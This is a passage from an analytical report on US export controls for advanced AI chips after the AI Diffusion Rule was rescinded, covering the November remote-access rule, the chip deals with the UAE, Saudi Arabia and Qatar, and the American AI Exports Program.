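| Who may run the chips abroad | Any company that qualifies | An approved American operator | Any company, with a license where required |
| Renting to Chinese companies | No general threshold | American cloud operator as safeguard | License above 12,000,000 TPP |
| Model weights | License for the most advanced closed models | Not mentioned | Control removed |

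The change helped Poland, whose place in the old rule Lutnick had used as his example. Polish companies no longer face a country cap and generally need no license. Brazil was in the same middle group as Poland, but its companies now need a license even for small orders that the old rule would have exempted.

### Whether to call it the replacement

There is a reasonable case for calling the new controls a replacement. BIS repealed the old rule and created the new controls in one document, and the new controls address Chinese companies getting advanced computing power through other countries, a problem BIS had cited in January 2025. Tom's Hardware had called the plan a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" in August. The Secretary can also add countries, which could make the system much broader without another full rulemaking.

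But Commerce presented the rule in its press release as a measure on remote access and did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule. In the legal text, BIS wrote that it was formalizing the rescission announced in May 2025, and it called the data center control "a logical extension of existing controls". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. He did not mention a new framework for allies in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

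The November rule's content is the stronger reason not to call it the replacement Commerce described. Commerce had promised a strategy for sharing American AI with trusted countries, and its regulatory agenda had described a framework for deploying the technology abroad. The withdrawn draft at least stated what a foreign government would have to offer for 100,000 or 200,000 chips. The November rule took the old rule's place in the regulations, but it mostly restricts sales and leaves friendly governments to infer that whatever it does not restrict is allowed.

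### After publication

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17, two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, and can revise the rule afterward. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider commenting on the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers.

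## Did deals with other governments do the job instead?

Deals set terms for a few Gulf countries but gave allies in general no rules to plan around. Gulf companies had needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023, which gave their governments a reason to negotiate that most allies lacked. The UAE, which Lutnick had used as his model in the Senate, is the best case for comparing his conditions with what happened.

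### From framework to shipment

Even after two governments reach an agreement, a seller cannot ship chips until BIS issues a license. The governments announce a framework, which in the UAE's case was not legally binding, and a company then applies for the license. BIS can refuse, or it can approve the sale on conditions, such as guarding the building that houses the chips, screening customers and reporting where the chips are. Those conditions bind the companies once BIS issues the license.

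The framework is publicized, but the license usually stays confidential, so outsiders learn about most approvals from leaks or from companies that choose to publish their own numbers.

### The UAE's terms in May 2025

The deal centered on a 5-gigawatt campus of data centers in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati AI company G42 would build, starting with 1 gigawatt. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Lutnick promised that American companies would operate the data centers. The computing power would be reserved for "US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers, according to the release. Rand Corporation researcher Lennart Heim estimated that the full campus could support 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The National (2025).

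Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth for G42. According to *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, an earlier plan had allowed only about 100,000 a year in total, and some officials thought the United States got too little for the increase. They also thought the accord's security conditions lacked detail. The public can't check those conditions, because the published summary, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), is only a few paragraphs long. It refers to "robust US security standards" without listing any, and gives no chip numbers.

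Officials and reporters described the matching investment in three ways. The White House said the UAE would "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, according to Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Lutnick told senators that the UAE would build for an equal number of chips. Bloomberg reported that the UAE would match its chip shipments dollar for dollar.

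An equal investment in American data centers would buy fewer chips than the UAE gets, because it also has to cover the other costs of a data center. Suppose chips make up 60 percent of the cost. If the UAE buys $10 billion of chips and puts $10 billion into American data centers, the American sites get only $6 billion of chips. The UAE would have to invest nearly $17 billion in those sites to match its own chip purchase. The White House's wording also seems to let the UAE count a loan to a project that an American company had already planned.

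### Licenses and deliveries

| Date | Recipient | Amount approved |
|---|---|---|
| Under Biden | Microsoft, for the UAE | 21,500 A100 equivalents accumulated |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | 60,400 A100 equivalents |
| By October 2025 | Oracle and other US companies, for the UAE | Several billion dollars' worth |
| November 2025 | G42, UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents |
| November 2025 | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents |

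Microsoft published its own figures, which may overlap with the October total. They are measured in A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. G42's approval was for far more computing power because it covered GB300s, Nvidia's best chip in late 2025, which is many times as powerful as the A100. A GB300 also has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, so G42's approval alone exceeded the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap for the whole UAE, about 50,000 H100s through 2027.

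BIS issued the first licenses only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest in the United States, a US official told Bloomberg, and it gave none to G42 at that stage. G42 got its approval on November 19, as did Humain, a Saudi AI company. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it was still discussing with the companies. People familiar with the approvals would not describe the security conditions to Bloomberg, according to Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*.

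The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived, a year after the framework. The first 500 megawatts of the campus were due to open by the end of 2026.

### The easing of July 10, 2026

BIS then dropped the license requirement for the UAE's most important buyers. The regulation, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets three sets of recipients import advanced chips without a license:

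- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Every other company in the UAE still needed a license. BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. BIS also moved the UAE into a group of countries that can receive many military and dual-use goods on easier terms. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE became the only member of that group outside the multilateral export control regimes.

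G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval, which expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives further notice. BIS wrote that they would have to reapply if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by then. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean moving a headquarters, incorporating in Delaware or selling a majority stake to Americans, and only the last would clearly change who controls the chips.

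The regulation does not limit how many chips the listed buyers can import, and does not make their access depend on investment in the United States. Before July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could hold back a license until an American project had begun. Now it would have to change the list or use G42's deadline in April. Commerce mentioned the investment in its announcement, BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), but said only that the UAE had "reaffirmed its commitment" to match.

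Elizabeth Warren called the decision corrupt. She said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that MGX had also used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance, but that nothing in the regulation showed these dealings had influenced Commerce. Warren wanted Lutnick and Kessler to explain the decision to Congress. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that Kessler defended it at a House hearing four days later.

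### How Lutnick's conditions fared

The UAE may well have made the matching investment, but nobody outside the two governments can verify it. In June 2026 Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the Emirati official in charge of the economic framework, reviewed a report that put the UAE well ahead of its first-year investment targets. The UAE Embassy's account of the meeting, *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026), gives no figures for individual data centers. The targets are part of a ten-year, $1.4 trillion pledge that also covers energy, aluminum, aviation and real estate, so the UAE could be behind on data centers even if it is ahead on the pledge as a whole. To check the matching investment, an outsider would need a list of the American sites with their size, opening dates and Emirati funding.

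The plans met Lutnick's condition about American operators for most of the chips but not all. Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the UAE's chips, which is consistent with G42 getting a fifth. But Lutnick had mentioned no such exception to senators. BIS approved G42 as a buyer in its own right in November 2025 and added Emirati government agencies in July 2026. An American partner may run some of G42's chips, but the regulation does not require this. The demand that G42 become a US company could be an attempt to meet Lutnick's condition after the fact.

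There is no public sign that Congress received the text Van Hollen had asked for. A private agreement in the same country got more scrutiny from Congress. Microsoft says that it and G42 consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses when they drew up binding security commitments for their partnership in 2024.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's deal has produced less than the UAE's. In November 2025, Commerce approved the same number of chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain as for the UAE's G42, on the same general conditions. It did not mention matching investment or an American operator when it announced either approval. Saudi Arabia did not get the upgrade that the UAE received in July 2026.

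Qatar's deal came on November 23, 2026, four days after the new rule on remote access took effect, so Commerce did not intend that rule to end country-by-country bargaining. The U.S. Department of Commerce valued the exports at tens of billions of dollars in its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The approval covers 300,000 chips, and up to 200,000 of them will go into American-owned data centers in Qatar, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

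Qatar set aside a share of up to two thirds for American companies, and the UAE set aside about four fifths. Neither share amounts to the blanket requirement that Lutnick described, and owning a data center is not quite the same as operating it. The UAE and Saudi approvals both carry security conditions, but Commerce has not published them, so it is unclear how similar they are.

### The American AI Exports Program

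Commerce also has a program to help American companies sell AI abroad. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025, and the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, runs it. In March 2026 the agency invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The groups had 90 days from April 1 to apply.

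The U.S. Department of Commerce's call, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), describes two kinds of group. One continuously offers a complete package to any trusted buyer. The other forms for a particular project and supplies only what it needs, so a data center that already has chips might buy only models and security. The Commerce Secretary chooses the groups after consulting other departments. Those chosen may get government loans, diplomatic help and priority in license reviews.

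Priority gets an application reviewed sooner, but the company still needs the license, and BIS still decides which countries or buyers need one. The program and the licensing rules are easy to confuse because Commerce announced the call three days after withdrawing its draft rule on chip exports. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) treats them as parallel initiatives, not successive steps in one policy.

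### Deals or a general rule

Sacks argued that a security agreement with a "trust but verify" approach could prevent smuggling, because AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", according to The National (2025). Inspectors would probably notice a missing server rack, but they can't tell who is using the racks over the internet by counting them. G42 is piloting a system to show American officials who is using them in real time, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, praised the system to Congress and called it voluntary, so G42 could switch it off unless the unpublished license conditions require it.

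Sacks also said that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East" and that Biden's had pushed Gulf countries toward Chinese suppliers. Some of his colleagues doubted that Chinese suppliers were much of a threat. Huawei had offered customers in the UAE only a few thousand older chips, plus remote access to better ones in China, and these colleagues took the offer as a sign of how little Huawei could supply.

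The case for deals as a source of investment is stronger. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, which is involved in the Abu Dhabi campus, argued that the United States needs partners with capital and energy who will reinvest "dollar for dollar" in American data centers. A general rule could also require matching investment, as the withdrawn draft did for the largest orders, but a negotiator can ask more of a rich country than of a poor one. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, objected that the UAE campus could undermine building AI in America. Whether he was right depends largely on the matching investment, which outsiders cannot check.

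This bargaining power comes from the license requirement, so a government that wants deals with every country has a reason to require licenses worldwide. Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the think tank Institute for Progress, raised this concern about the draft rule. He accepted that it could help prevent chips from spreading, but thought its worldwide scope suggested that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security.

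Deals have not been especially fast either. The first licenses for American companies took about four months, G42's took six, and Emirati officials grew frustrated with the pace. Still, the UAE got chips within about a year, while the promised replacement rule had not appeared.

Warren and Rounds wanted a general rule. In their July 2025 letter, they warned that subsidies and preferential treatment abroad could draw American companies' data centers out of the country, according to the Senate Banking Committee. A general rule could impose the same security requirements in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, and companies could read them before investing. It would also make favoritism harder to hide, because when BIS lists companies by name without publishing its criteria, a rejected competitor can't tell whether it failed a security test or lacked connections.

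Kessler told Congress that the AI Diffusion Rule would have stymied the global AI ecosystem. That objection applies to one rule's contents, and Commerce could have written a lighter rule. A better argument for deals is that they can also produce predictable terms. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the July regulation left no more room for debate within the administration, which gives the companies on the list useful certainty. Morgan Lewis expects BIS to use the UAE regulation as a template for other countries.

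A general rule would not guarantee public consultation either. BIS issued the UAE regulation without inviting comments, under a legal exemption that covers its export rules generally. But with a general rule, Congress would at least have had a public text to examine before companies shipped the chips.
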